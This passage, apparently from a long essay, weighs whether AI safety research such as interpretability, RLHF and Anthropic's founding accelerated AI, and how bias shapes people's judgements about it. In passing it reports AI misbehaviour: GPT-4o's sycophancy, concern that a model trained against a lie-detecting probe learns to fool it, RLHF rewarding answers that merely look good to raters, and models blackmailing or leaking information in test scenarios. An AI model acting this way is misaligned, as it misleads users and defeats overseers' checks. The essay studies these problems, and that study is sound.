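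Potts also acknowledges that he can't point to a comparable success in safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its later training and its instructions. As far as the public knows, analysis of the model's internals played no part.

### Interpretability inside the training process

Since 2025, researchers have also used interpretability to train models directly. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reported the best-known result in February 2026. It built probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect when the model was probably making something up. It then used the probes' scores as the reward in reinforcement learning to teach the model to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. After this training, and with the probes running alongside it, the 12-billion-parameter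 version of Google's Gemma 3 was 58% less likely to hallucinate, and its scores on standard benchmarks stayed about the same.

Concept ablation fine-tuning, a method from July 2025, blocks unwanted concepts inside a model while it trains. Models trained to write insecure code sometimes start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Blocking the relevant concepts cut such answers by about a factor of ten, and the models still learned the coding task.

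Both results are improvements in reliability or behaviour, and neither made a model better at mathematics or programming. A model that invents fewer facts is still easier to sell, so Goodfire's method could bring in money even if it adds no new abilities. But a developer can also reduce hallucinations by paying for a stronger model to check claims against the web, so the probes' main advantage is that they cost less. Goodfire raised $150 million the same month and has an obvious interest in showing that interpretability improves products.

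Large developers don't appear to depend on interpretability to train their models yet. Nvidia's summary of how it trained Nemotron 3.5 Super lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning with checkable answers, RLHF and distillation from specialist models, but not interpretability.

Some safety researchers also worry that a model trained against a probe may learn to fool the probe instead of becoming honest. The developer's product would then behave better, but the probe would be less reliable at detecting lies.

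### Whether to publish

H3 was one reason that Chan and Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research soon afterwards, wrote in April 2023 about publishing interpretability research. They thought no general rule would work, and that researchers should weigh how much each finding would help alignment against how much it would help capabilities. They considered fundamental insights into how networks work the riskiest, because these can change how people design or train models. They thought tools for detecting a particular behaviour carried less risk, and another example of a known kind of circuit very little.

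Hobbhahn and Chan also treated publication as a matter of degree. A researcher can send a document to a few trusted colleagues, post it on a forum read mostly by safety researchers, release a paper, or submit it to a major conference. They advised starting with the small circle when a finding could greatly advance capabilities, since nobody can retract an idea once it is online. They were not very reassured by a record of harmless publications, because if a few findings have most of the impact, five safe publications are little evidence that the sixth will be safe.

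Nate Soares made a stronger case for secrecy that spring in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*. He supported interpretability, and guessed the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities. But if the field became good enough to make a real difference to safety, he expected it to find serious capability improvements first, and thought it would have to go private before it did. He proposed a network of researchers from different organisations who would share results freely and promise not to use them to advance frontier capabilities. He also thought people should worry about openly published capabilities research long before worrying about interpretability.

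A commenter replied to Soares that secrecy does more harm than he acknowledged, because interpretability consists of tools as well as ideas, and software libraries improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults. The commenter would prefer a world in which, after five years, capabilities were six months further ahead but everyone could look inside their models, to one with neither the acceleration nor the tools. That trade is attractive only if the tools work well enough to reveal something dangerous. Two years later, Potts failed to find a safety success, which is a reason to doubt that they do.

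Neel Nanda, who worked on the induction heads paper, objected that barriers to sharing would be toxic to a young academic field. He thought that research too harmful to publish was usually not worth doing. He also told newcomers to worry less, because an unsupervised first project is very unlikely to affect anything.

Another participant in the discussion of H3 took the opposite view, arguing that improving capabilities is easier than alignment and far more people work on it, so capabilities researchers will usually be the first to exploit a general finding. This participant wanted interpretability researchers to concentrate on models' values, where a discovery would be harder to use for anything else. Someone replied that if capabilities are easier to improve because there are many ways to do it, one more may add very little, while a single workable approach to alignment could be very valuable.

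H3 fits that answer well, since it was one of several routes to the same kind of model. But it also supports a warning from the discussion of Soares's post that capabilities researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas as models grow and trial and error gets more expensive. The recall tasks gave model designers a cheap substitute for that trial and error, and any future finding that lets researchers predict a large model's performance from a tiny one would be valuable to every lab.

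If Anthropic had kept induction heads private in 2022, Fu and colleagues could still have built on the 2016 recall task and Google's hybrid. Secrecy might have delayed their H3 model by some months and today's hybrids by much less. Researchers outside Anthropic would have had to rediscover induction heads before they could test whether larger models use the same mechanism.

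## When faster progress is a net harm

Judging whether it would have been worthwhile to keep the induction heads research private requires putting a value on the time gained, and many arguments about acceleration skip this step. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic argued that Christiano's work was neutral if others would have done it anyway, and otherwise net-negative because it improved capabilities. Christiano replied that any negative effect "must be quantitatively compared against positive effects". He also rejected the idea that replaceable work is neutral, arguing that the main effect of most science and engineering is to get things done sooner.

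### The net-effect equation

The comparison Christiano asked for can be written as

net harm = cost of lost time + cost of more racing − safety gained

All three terms need the same unit, such as percentage points of the probability of an AI catastrophe. The harm from lost time is the number of weeks lost multiplied by how much a week of preparation would have lowered that probability. The harm from racing should include only lost care, such as skipped tests or weaker security, because the weeks that racing cuts from development are already in the equation. Safety gained must be measured against the same baseline as the lost weeks.

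Only the number of weeks is independent of people's views about AI risk. A week of preparation has almost no value to someone who thinks a catastrophe is nearly impossible, or to someone who thinks it is nearly certain whatever anyone does. Losing time does the most harm if the outcome is still open and people would use the time well. The safety term depends on whether today's methods will work on much stronger systems. The racing term depends on whether a catastrophe would come from carelessness or from a problem that even careful developers couldn't solve.

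The harm also depends on when the acceleration happens. Christiano didn't think that bringing a public awakening like ChatGPT's forward by a week did much harm, partly because so little work on reducing AI risk was going on each week in 2018. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* likewise argues that time is more valuable near the end, when researchers have more powerful models to study. This makes early acceleration seem fairly harmless, but only if safety work grows in step with AI. The development of laws and university courses depends mostly on how much time passes, so a week lost in 2018 means one week less for them at the end, when the work is most valuable.

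The equation leaves out the ordinary benefits of AI, which could outweigh the harm from lost time. *when technology goes bad* describes a scenario from the economist Charles Jones in which AI raises yearly growth in income per person from 2% to 10%, with a 1% risk each year of killing everyone. The right choice depends on how quickly extra wealth stops making people better off. Under one of Jones's two assumptions about this, people would run the AI for about 40 years and accept a one in three chance of extinction, while under the other they would stop after four or five years.

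### The overhang argument

Some people think slowing AI down could be harmful. AI Impacts defines an overhang as how much leading labs could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. If a lab stops training larger models for a year, its progress may resume at the old pace, so every later milestone comes a year late. Or the lab may catch up to where it would have been, so the pause only replaces steady progress with a sudden jump. AI Impacts expects something in between.

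A sudden jump matters because it would leave researchers less time to study each generation of models before the next. Suppose dangerous AI is 24 months away. Developers pause for 12 months, then make the remaining 24 months of progress in 18 because chips have improved. Dangerous AI arrives in month 30, but researchers spend only 18 months working with steadily stronger models, not 24. If a month of work with steadily stronger models is worth w months of work during the pause, the pause provides 12 + 18w units of preparation, compared with 24w without it. The pause therefore helps if w is less than 2. If progress resumed at the old pace, the pause would help whatever the value of w.

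Christiano used a version of this argument to defend RLHF. He wrote that without RLHF, people would have underestimated language models for longer, and change would have been faster and more abrupt once they noticed. He would also rather have the first AI that transforms the world cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, presumably because a field that already spends heavily has less room to increase its spending suddenly. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing progress by avoiding RLHF.

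### What builds up during a delay

Whether he was right depends on which resources accumulate during a delay, and whether the delay also slows their growth.

| Resource | What happens to it during a delay | How the delay slows its growth |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Manufacturers keep improving them for other customers | Fewer orders from AI companies |
| Algorithms | Researchers keep testing ideas on smaller models | Less funding, fewer recruits and no full-scale tests |
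| Money | Investors can hold it back or spend it elsewhere | Less excitement about AI |
| Trained models that few people use | Labs can keep training more of them | Less revenue to pay for larger ones |
| Experience with larger models | It stops accumulating | Nobody trains larger models |

The critics' reply focuses on the last column. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* objects that people shouldn't assume a side effect of a pause would outweigh its main effect without looking at the details. A pause would reduce demand for nearly everything AI progress needs, including chips, research and new staff. Labs also couldn't do all the missing work at once afterwards, because much of it would have to happen in sequence.

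A commenter answered with a calculation for a three-year pause. After three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times as good as the last, the same money would buy 64 times as much computing. Equal progress in algorithms would raise this to 4,096 times, and doubling budgets every year would raise it to about 32,000 times. But Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every two years, so three years would bring only one and a half generations. The hardware and algorithm factors would then fall to 8 each, and the total to 512. That would still be an alarming jump, but the calculation assumes that chipmakers and investors would carry on as before. Other commenters made the better point that a realistic pause would stop only the largest training runs. Companies would still buy chips to run existing models, and most research would continue.

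History gives the overhang argument little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where progress was interrupted from outside and then rapidly caught up. The search found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. World War II stopped progress in 1939, and it didn't properly resume until a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Two years of very fast progress followed, though not quite enough to return to the old trend. Jet engines had improved in the meantime because of demand from air forces and airlines, with almost none coming from record-breaking cars.

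A reader of AI Impacts objected that progress in most technologies is limited by how much research goes into them, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper with or without a pause. AI would then resemble the jet car, but that comparison is less convincing now than it was in 2018. AI companies bought a small share of the world's graphics chips then, and they are now the main customers for the most advanced ones.

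Some of the proposed reasons why overhangs are rare don't apply to RLHF. One is that governments seldom lift a temporary ban completely, but nobody would have banned RLHF, and a missing technique can be discovered at any time. Unused capability also did build up before ChatGPT, since OpenAI had finished training GPT-3.5 months earlier. If the first popular chatbot had come a few months later, the public would probably have met a stronger model first and been more surprised. But a delay of several years would have left much less money to train stronger models. Christiano's argument is therefore strongest for short delays, when avoiding RLHF would have gained the least time.

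### Differential technological development

People can try to change the order in which technologies arrive as well as the speed. In 2002 Bostrom called this differential technological development: slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For example, vaccines and disease sensors should come before new biological weapons. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) compares this approach to promoting low-emission technologies to limit climate change. The approach requires people to foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, and the paper says both are sometimes possible.

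Evaluators can score a method that helps both safety and capability by the time between the arrival of a danger and the arrival of a defence against it. Suppose AI that could help someone design a pandemic virus would arrive in month 60, and filters that reliably prevent this would arrive in month 66. The world would be exposed for six months.

| Effect of the method | AI arrives | Filters arrive | Months exposed |
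|---|---|---|---|
| None | month 60 | month 66 | 6 |
| AI 2 months sooner, filters 5 months sooner | month 58 | month 61 | 3 |
| Both 2 months sooner | month 58 | month 64 | 6 |
| AI 2 months sooner, filters 1 month sooner | month 58 | month 65 | 7 |

The method speeds up AI by two months in every case, but it can shorten the period of danger, lengthen it or leave it unchanged. Bostrom considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, except when a responsible country makes them, because its lead over potential enemies is an advantage. Anthropic's supporters make a similar argument about a careful lab at the frontier.

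RLHF's effect on safety depends on the danger. It has helped companies train models to refuse requests for help with weapons. It does less against an AI that deceives the people supervising it, because it rewards answers that look good to them. Christiano knew this when he worked on RLHF, and he valued it largely as a step towards methods in which AI systems help people judge what they couldn't judge alone. How much RLHF helps against deception therefore depends mostly on whether those methods work.

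The classification is often disputed even for simpler technologies. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of a missile shield, which sounds purely defensive but could tempt its owner to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper put superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could speed up defences against dangerous nanotechnology. Few people would now call building superintelligence a safety measure. Nielsen suspects that these judgements depend partly on which danger people are discussing at the time, which in 2002 was nanotechnology.

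### Whether safety scores measure safety

The safety term is also hard to measure, because a more capable model often gets a better safety score without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the 12 scores that varied most between models. This combination, the capabilities score, accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' test scores.

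For each safety benchmark, the team compared the models' ranking on safety with their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that they are opposite. In the table, a higher safety score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
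| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.81 to −0.88 |

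The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the top three safety benchmarks correlated with them at least as strongly. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked general capability and the computing power used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as safety progress, which they call safetywashing. They advised safety researchers to concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve by itself.

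This is a good reason to be suspicious of large claims about safety gained. But the correlations don't measure capability externalities. A benchmark's correlation of 0.8 doesn't show that safety research in that area mostly improves capabilities, because the study didn't test how changing the research would affect them. It compared 26 models that differed in size, training data and developer, and the most likely explanation for the high correlations is that more capable models do better on most tests.

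The negative results show how badly that reading can go wrong. It would imply that teaching a model not to flatter people makes it much less capable. It would also leave out the main criticism of RLHF, that it attracted money by making models easier to sell.

Researchers could measure an externality directly by applying a safety method to one copy of a model, leaving another copy alone, and testing the capabilities of both. The result can differ greatly from a correlation across models. For example, RLHF left GPT-4's average exam score almost unchanged, although more capable models tend to be better at giving answers people prefer. Ren and colleagues found a similar contrast in the Brier score, which measures the accuracy of a model's stated probabilities. The score can be a fair way to compare methods of improving those probabilities in a single model, but across language models its correlation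 with plain accuracy was 0.96, so it mostly measured which model knew more.

Later benchmarks better separate safety from general ability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models lie under pressure, as distinct from being mistaken, and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions when they have the means, reported a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety.

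These correlations also depend heavily on which models researchers include. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that more capable models were more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios. The correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 across 21 models but shrank to −0.16 across 40. Two safety benchmarks appeared to trade off against each other among seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the trade-off disappeared among 18. Within individual companies, the correlations between capability and safety averaged near zero, while models of similar capability from different companies differed in safety. Developers' choices may explain this, but Wang and colleagues caution that none of these findings establish causation.

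### Eight weeks and two verdicts

Suppose Ada and Ben agree that a new training method brought powerful AI forward by eight weeks, which is within the plausible range for ChatGPT's release. They also agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is about 20% and that the method made labs slightly more careless. All the numbers in this example are invented, and the others are in percentage points of that chance.

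Ada thinks people would use extra time well, so she counts each lost week as a loss of 0.025 points. She expects the method to fail once models can fool the people who rate them. Ben thinks most useful safety work will happen later, with stronger models, so he values an early week at only 0.005 points. He expects that work to build on the method.

| Term | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of eight lost weeks | 0.20 | 0.04 |
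| Cost of more racing | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Safety gained | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Net harm | +0.25 | −0.16 |

Ada concludes that the method did harm, and Ben that it did good. Better evidence about the acceleration wouldn't resolve their disagreement. Ada would still object if the method had saved no time, because she thinks the harm from racing outweighs the safety gained, and Ben would approve of any acceleration up to 40 weeks. Evidence that the method keeps working on stronger models would matter far more. If it persuaded Ada to accept Ben's figure for safety gained, the net harm she calculates would fall to exactly zero, even if she kept her own weighting of the lost time.

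## Why people on each side may misjudge the counterfactual

Ada and Ben are invented, so they have no stake in who is right. Most real people who make such estimates have money, friends or a reputation at stake. This encourages motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. But people with no stake also misjudge history once they know how it ended.

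### Knowing how it turned out

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight bias in 1975, reprinted in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In one, 100 students in Jerusalem read a short account of a war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of 20 did not learn how the war ended. The other four groups each read that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened. All the students then estimated the probability of each outcome, based on the account.

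| Outcome | Average probability, ending not given | Average probability from students told it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff also tested three other events and more groups of students. In all 24 comparisons, hearing that an outcome had happened made it seem more likely, by 10.8 percentage points on average. The reported outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students rated the relevance of the fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" at 5.8 out of 7 if they thought the British had won, and 4.1 if they thought the Gurkhas had.

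In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know the ending, and they still overestimated what they would have known. Fischhoff and Beyth concluded that people generally can't tell how much knowing an outcome has changed their judgement.

Attempts to replicate hindsight bias have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, from 2021, and two failures, from 2024 and 2025. The successful replication had 890 participants and found an average shift of 0.6 standard deviations. A 2004 review of 95 studies found a smaller average effect, about 0.4, so the bias is probably real but moderate.

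Hindsight can help both sides of the dispute about AI, because it can exaggerate how much people should have foreseen and how replaceable they were. Critics who know that ChatGPT set off a boom may find it obvious that OpenAI's founders should have seen it coming, although in 2018 Musk gave the company no chance of staying relevant. Defenders who know that several labs built large language models may find it just as obvious that someone would have built them anyway.

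### Almost right but never almost wrong

Philip Tetlock, who helped collect the rules for disciplined counterfactuals, reported in 1998 that experts whose predictions had failed often said the predicted outcome had almost happened. For example, some who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to hold on to power pointed out that the coup attempt of August 1991 nearly succeeded. Experts were much less willing to accept that their correct predictions had almost failed.

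Tetlock and Lebow, in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), found a similar pattern among professional observers of world politics. Observers who were most committed to a general theory of history, and most eager for a settled explanation, were more likely to reject accounts of how an outcome they had already explained could easily have been different.

Christiano said that he tends to think fundamentals matter more, while Habryka sees events as more contingent and random. He finds Habryka's view implausible for other technologies too. Even without a financial interest, someone with Christiano's outlook will doubt that a missed introduction to Peter Thiel could have ended DeepMind, while someone with Habryka's will find it easy to believe.

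### Two readings of the same 27 pages

The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein studied what happens when people have a stake in the outcome. In one experiment, 98 business students read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist suing a driver for $100,000. Each pair, a plaintiff and a defendant, had 30 minutes to settle. If they failed, the plaintiff would receive whatever a real judge had awarded after reading the same pages. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and the results counted towards the students' grades.

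Before bargaining, each student playing plaintiff or defendant guessed the judge's award. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) reported in *Creating Convergence* that, under ordinary conditions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. The students showed self-serving bias, as their guesses favoured their own side even though they were rewarded for accuracy.

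In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) attribute the bias largely to how people read the evidence. When students learned which side they were on only after reading the case, 6% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 28% when they knew beforehand. In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) found that a larger bias strongly predicted longer simulated strikes.

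Babcock and Loewenstein describe a field study of pay talks in Pennsylvania, in which teachers' unions and school boards listed the districts they considered comparable to their own. Teachers in the unions' chosen districts earned about $700 a year more than those in the boards' districts. People judging an AI lab's impact can likewise choose a baseline that favors their side. Anthropic's supporters can assume that without it OpenAI would be stronger, while its critics can assume that there would be one fewer lab, and both assumptions are reasonable enough to defend.

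### What staff and funders have at stake

Suppose an Anthropic employee owns 0.001% of the company. Those shares were worth about $17.6 million after the first day of trading and about $10 million at the end of November. If a pause in AI development then halved the share price, the employee would lose another $5 million.

Many of the staff plan to give much of this money away, which changes the incentive but doesn't remove it, and could even make them care more about the share price than a selfish person would. An employee explained in the comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic* that the company matches relatively early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their equity. If the employee in our example donates $5 million in shares and Anthropic adds $15 million, halving the share price before anyone sells would cost the charities $10 million and the employee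 $2.5 million.

The wider safety movement also has a financial stake in Anthropic. *Most Anthropic equity that will ever be used for longtermist* observes that most money set aside for longtermist causes, which aim to improve the far future, is now in Anthropic shares. Safety groups that criticise the company may therefore depend on donors who get richer when it succeeds. The post argues that anyone allocating this money afresh would put only a small fraction of it in Anthropic. Selling shares would also reduce the conflict of interest.

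In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin claims that dozens of people who work on capabilities at Anthropic would refuse to do so at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Someone replied by asking why they would want an extra dollar if misaligned AI then killed them along with everyone else. That is a good argument that they aren't knowingly trading survival for money, but motivated reasoning doesn't require a knowing trade. A person with shares in the company only has to find the argument for a 5% risk a little more persuasive than the argument for 20%.

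Identity may distort these judgments more than money does. Zarkesh, who accuses Anthropic of speeding up the AI race, writes that people who see themselves as altruists find it extraordinarily uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying it can't trust others to lead. This gives its staff a reason to think badly of their competitors, especially Sam Altman, because a kinder view of OpenAI would make their own work harder to defend. Zarkesh became less comfortable with that work after seeing rivals come to share many of Anthropic's concerns.

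Ivan Vendrov, who worked at Anthropic until about three years ago, gives a similar account in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (2026). He thinks the organisation will do almost anything to gain power as long as it doesn't look like the bad guys, or at any rate "not worse than Sam Altman". He believes the staff want to be good in their own eyes and those of the people they admire, and that the company has made serious sacrifices for this, so he doesn't consider it cynical. But a standard based on comparison with a rival gets easier to meet whenever the rival behaves badly.

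Friendship makes these misjudgments harder to notice. As Nolan reports, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, so the people best placed to criticise them were often former colleagues. Zarkesh found that biases are hard to recognise among intelligent, well-intentioned people who share them, and didn't fully appreciate "the extent of my own motivated reasoning" until after leaving.

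Zarkesh's testimony is unusually candid and describes the mechanism from first-hand experience. It is weaker evidence that Zarkesh's new view is accurate, because Zarkesh spent the next three months talking with people at other labs, safety advocates and journalists, who have biases of their own.

### Jaan Tallinn's second thoughts

Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first funding round of $124 million. In April 2023 he told the news site Semafor that his strategy had been to "displace money that doesn't care". He now thought that "Plan A failed", according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*. He had been ambivalent about Anthropic from the start because he thought it was good to have a company focused on safety, but "this is proliferation". He still considered Anthropic far more safety-conscious than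 any other lab he had seen, but he wasn't sure anyone should be building such systems.

In a 2025 LessWrong discussion he was less regretful. He wrote that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising funds, and that in most alternative histories venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic from the beginning. A world in which he had declined to invest didn't seem obviously better to him. He added that he can give more to safety work when his investments do well, but accepted that it was fair to ask what would happen if every investor who shared his worries followed the same policy.

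Tallinn assumes that other investors would have replaced his money in Anthropic, but that those investors would not have made his donations. The assumption about donations is reasonable, because an ordinary venture capitalist would probably not have spent the profits on AI safety. His claim about displacement is weaker, because a venture capitalist whose investment he displaced would still have had the money and may have put it into another AI company. Anthropic would then have had the same budget with or without Tallinn, but his investment would have increased funding for the AI industry as a whole.

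The computer engineer Wei Dai turned down an invitation to invest in the same round. Dai recalls that it valued Anthropic at $1 billion, about a thousandth of the company's value at the end of November. Dai didn't want to signal approval and worried about becoming biased in Anthropic's favour. Refusing creates the opposite interest, because few people want to conclude that they gave up a fortune for nothing.

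### What critics have at stake

Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's critics work for competitors. An OpenAI researcher's attack on Anthropic's safety tests may be correct, but it also helps OpenAI. Musk was running a rival AI company, xAI, when he sued OpenAI. Steven Adler, a harsh critic of Anthropic, used to work at OpenAI and has since co-founded a company that sets safety benchmarks for AI developers, according to Nolan. Demand for outside benchmarks presumably rises when people distrust the labs' own.

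Other critics have predictions to defend. Habryka told Christiano that he had argued for about two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling AI. If ChatGPT succeeded because of RLHF, Habryka had been right when others weren't, so he had as much reason to find a large effect as Christiano had to find a small one.

A person's standing within a movement can also affect their judgement. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1954 study in which Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same rough football match between their universities and counted the infractions. Each group counted fewer infractions by its own team than the other university's students did, though neither was paid to favour its side. A safety advocate whose friends have all signed a statement against Anthropic may find it similarly hard to notice something the company did well.

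Jacob Coxon is a critic who is harder to suspect of self-interest. He resigned from Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is good evidence that he is sincere. But his announcement had more than 115 million views within days, and people who have given up a lot for a belief rarely want to find out it was wrong.

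People may also misjudge the counterfactual because they want old warnings to have mattered. If Yudkowsky set off the AI race by alarming the wrong people, he is to blame for it, but he is also one of the most influential people of the century. The alternative, that Google and cheap computer chips would have produced much the same result without him, reduces both his guilt and his importance. It is hard to predict whether guilt or pride will have more influence on any one person's judgment.

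### Replaceable harms and irreplaceable benefits

One sign of motivated reasoning is treating a lab's harms as replaceable and its benefits as irreplaceable, or the reverse. Readers can see this in the argument itself, without guessing at motives. Suppose a lab's work did 10 units of harm and 10 of good. If replaceability is the share of each that would have happened without that work, the counterfactual effect of each is 10 × (1 − its replaceability).

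| Replaceability of the harm | Replaceability of the benefit | Net effect of the lab |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| 20% | 20% | 8 − 8 = 0 |
| 80% | 20% | 8 − 2 = +6 |
| 20% | 80% | 2 − 8 = −6 |

The lab does exactly the same things in every row. The last two verdicts come entirely from treating harm and benefit differently.

A commenter on *Amazon to invest up to USD4 billion in Anthropic* made an argument similar to the third row. Without Anthropic, the commenter wrote, Amazon would have put billions into an AI company indifferent to safety, so Anthropic was in effect taxing that money, at very roughly 50%, to pay for alignment research. This assumes that the spending on capabilities would have happened anyway and the safety research would not. The first assumption is plausible, but the second is doubtful for Anthropic's early researchers, many of whom would surely have done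 safety work elsewhere.

Critics in the fourth row think that without Anthropic, rivals would have matched its safety practices but not its speed. Each half of that claim needs its own evidence. OpenAI followed Anthropic by about three months on both computer use and safety frameworks, so anyone who takes the computer use gap as proof that the technology was coming anyway should be ready to say the same about the framework.

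Habryka accused defenders of RLHF of inconsistency. He recalled that, before ChatGPT, people working on the method had told him their research mattered because it probably wouldn't happen otherwise. He objected when they later played down its commercial effects by saying that somebody else would have done it. He included Christiano among these people, but added that he might be misremembering.

Christiano replied that his position hadn't changed. He had always thought someone else would probably develop RLHF, and that if others never adopted it, this would most likely be because cruder methods worked just as well. He also applied replaceability to the benefits of his own work. He wrote that the best argument that his work had little impact was that most of the research meant to follow RLHF didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size, so he could have worked on something else while waiting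 for others to develop RLHF. He had expected the follow-up methods to work on models about 100 times smaller than they turned out to need.

Judging by what both men wrote, Christiano is consistent, because his estimate that he sped AI up by only a few days fits a modest view of what he achieved. Habryka's complaint may still be true of other people, or of what Christiano said in private, but neither man's memory can settle that, because people can misremember their past judgments. After Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow in 1972, for example, people who had predicted the results tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to whatever they thought had happened.

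### Why bias doesn't refute a claim

Nearly everyone in this dispute has a motive, but identifying it does little to show whether their claim is true. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab did no harm. A loyal employee has a 95% chance of saying the lab did no harm if that is true, and a 90% chance of saying so if it is false. Hearing the employee say so should raise the outsider's estimate to about 51%. The employee's bias makes the statement very weak evidence that the lab did no harm, but doesn't make it evidence of harm.

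An admission of harm, by contrast, can be strong evidence. If the employee would admit to harm 20% of the time when there was some and 2% of the time when there wasn't, an admission raises the chance of harm from 50% to 91%. This is why Christiano's concession about safety researchers who trained large language models is stronger evidence than most of what either side says about its opponents.

Arguments and documents from an interested party don't lose value the way its bare opinions do. Zarkesh expects each lab's preferences about regulation to follow its competitive interests, and suspects OpenAI may favour perplexity as a limit on AI because the measure suits it. Jared Kaplan's objections to perplexity may suit Anthropic just as well. Neither suspicion helps decide whether labs can game the measure, but researchers can test that.

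### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Knowing about self-serving bias is not enough to prevent it. In an earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, Babcock and Loewenstein told participants about the bias, but neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations fell. The participants expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think that they themselves were immune. A report like Zarkesh's may likewise lead readers who already dislike Anthropic to see bias in their opponents but not in themselves.

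Arguing against oneself works much better. Babcock and colleagues asked half of their pairs to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining.

| | Ordinary conditions | After listing weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides' guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal fees | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The experiment had only 49 pairs, all students, and some may have guessed what the researchers wanted. But in other studies, listing reasons they might be wrong also reduced people's overconfidence and hindsight bias. In this dispute, a defender of Anthropic would write down the best evidence that Anthropic made OpenAI hurry, and a critic would write down the best evidence that OpenAI was hurrying anyway.

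Tetlock and Lebow found that experts could surprise themselves by imagining alternative histories in detail, but the more effort they put into it, the more likely they were to assign too much probability to too many scenarios. A simple check is to make sure the probabilities of all the alternatives add up to 100%.

Using the same baseline for harms and benefits takes no extra work. I know of no experiment on whether it reduces bias, but it exposes the inconsistency in the table above. Anyone who imagines history without Anthropic has to remove both Claude and the scaling policy, then ask who else would have supplied each.

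People can also form a judgement before they take a side, which the lawsuit experiment suggests helps a great deal. Someone with a job offer from a lab would therefore do well to write down an estimate of its impact before accepting. One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 similarly listed in advance what would make them quit, and resolved not to count pay or pledged donations as a reason to stay. The list included a severe or wilful violation of the company's scaling policy. After Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, a critic asked what could still count as a violation if the company was free to rewrite the policy. Conditions for changing one's mind work best when they specify an observable event and a date, such as OpenAI or Google postponing a training run by June 2027.

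Recorded predictions protect against faulty memory, and scoring them can make people more accurate. Tetlock said in a class published by Edge (2015) that forecasting tournaments had improved accuracy by selecting good forecasters, training them, putting them in teams and combining their estimates well. He also called the tournaments a method in its infancy. Nobody can score a counterfactual forecast this way, because there is no observed outcome to compare it with.

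Disclosing interests is useful to readers but may not make the person disclosing them any fairer. In 2005 Loewenstein, with Daylian Cain and Don Moore, had people guess the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more for high guesses suggested about $20 on average if their incentive was secret and $24 if they had to reveal it. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to offset the increase. An Anthropic shareholder who opens with a disclosure may similarly feel free to argue harder.

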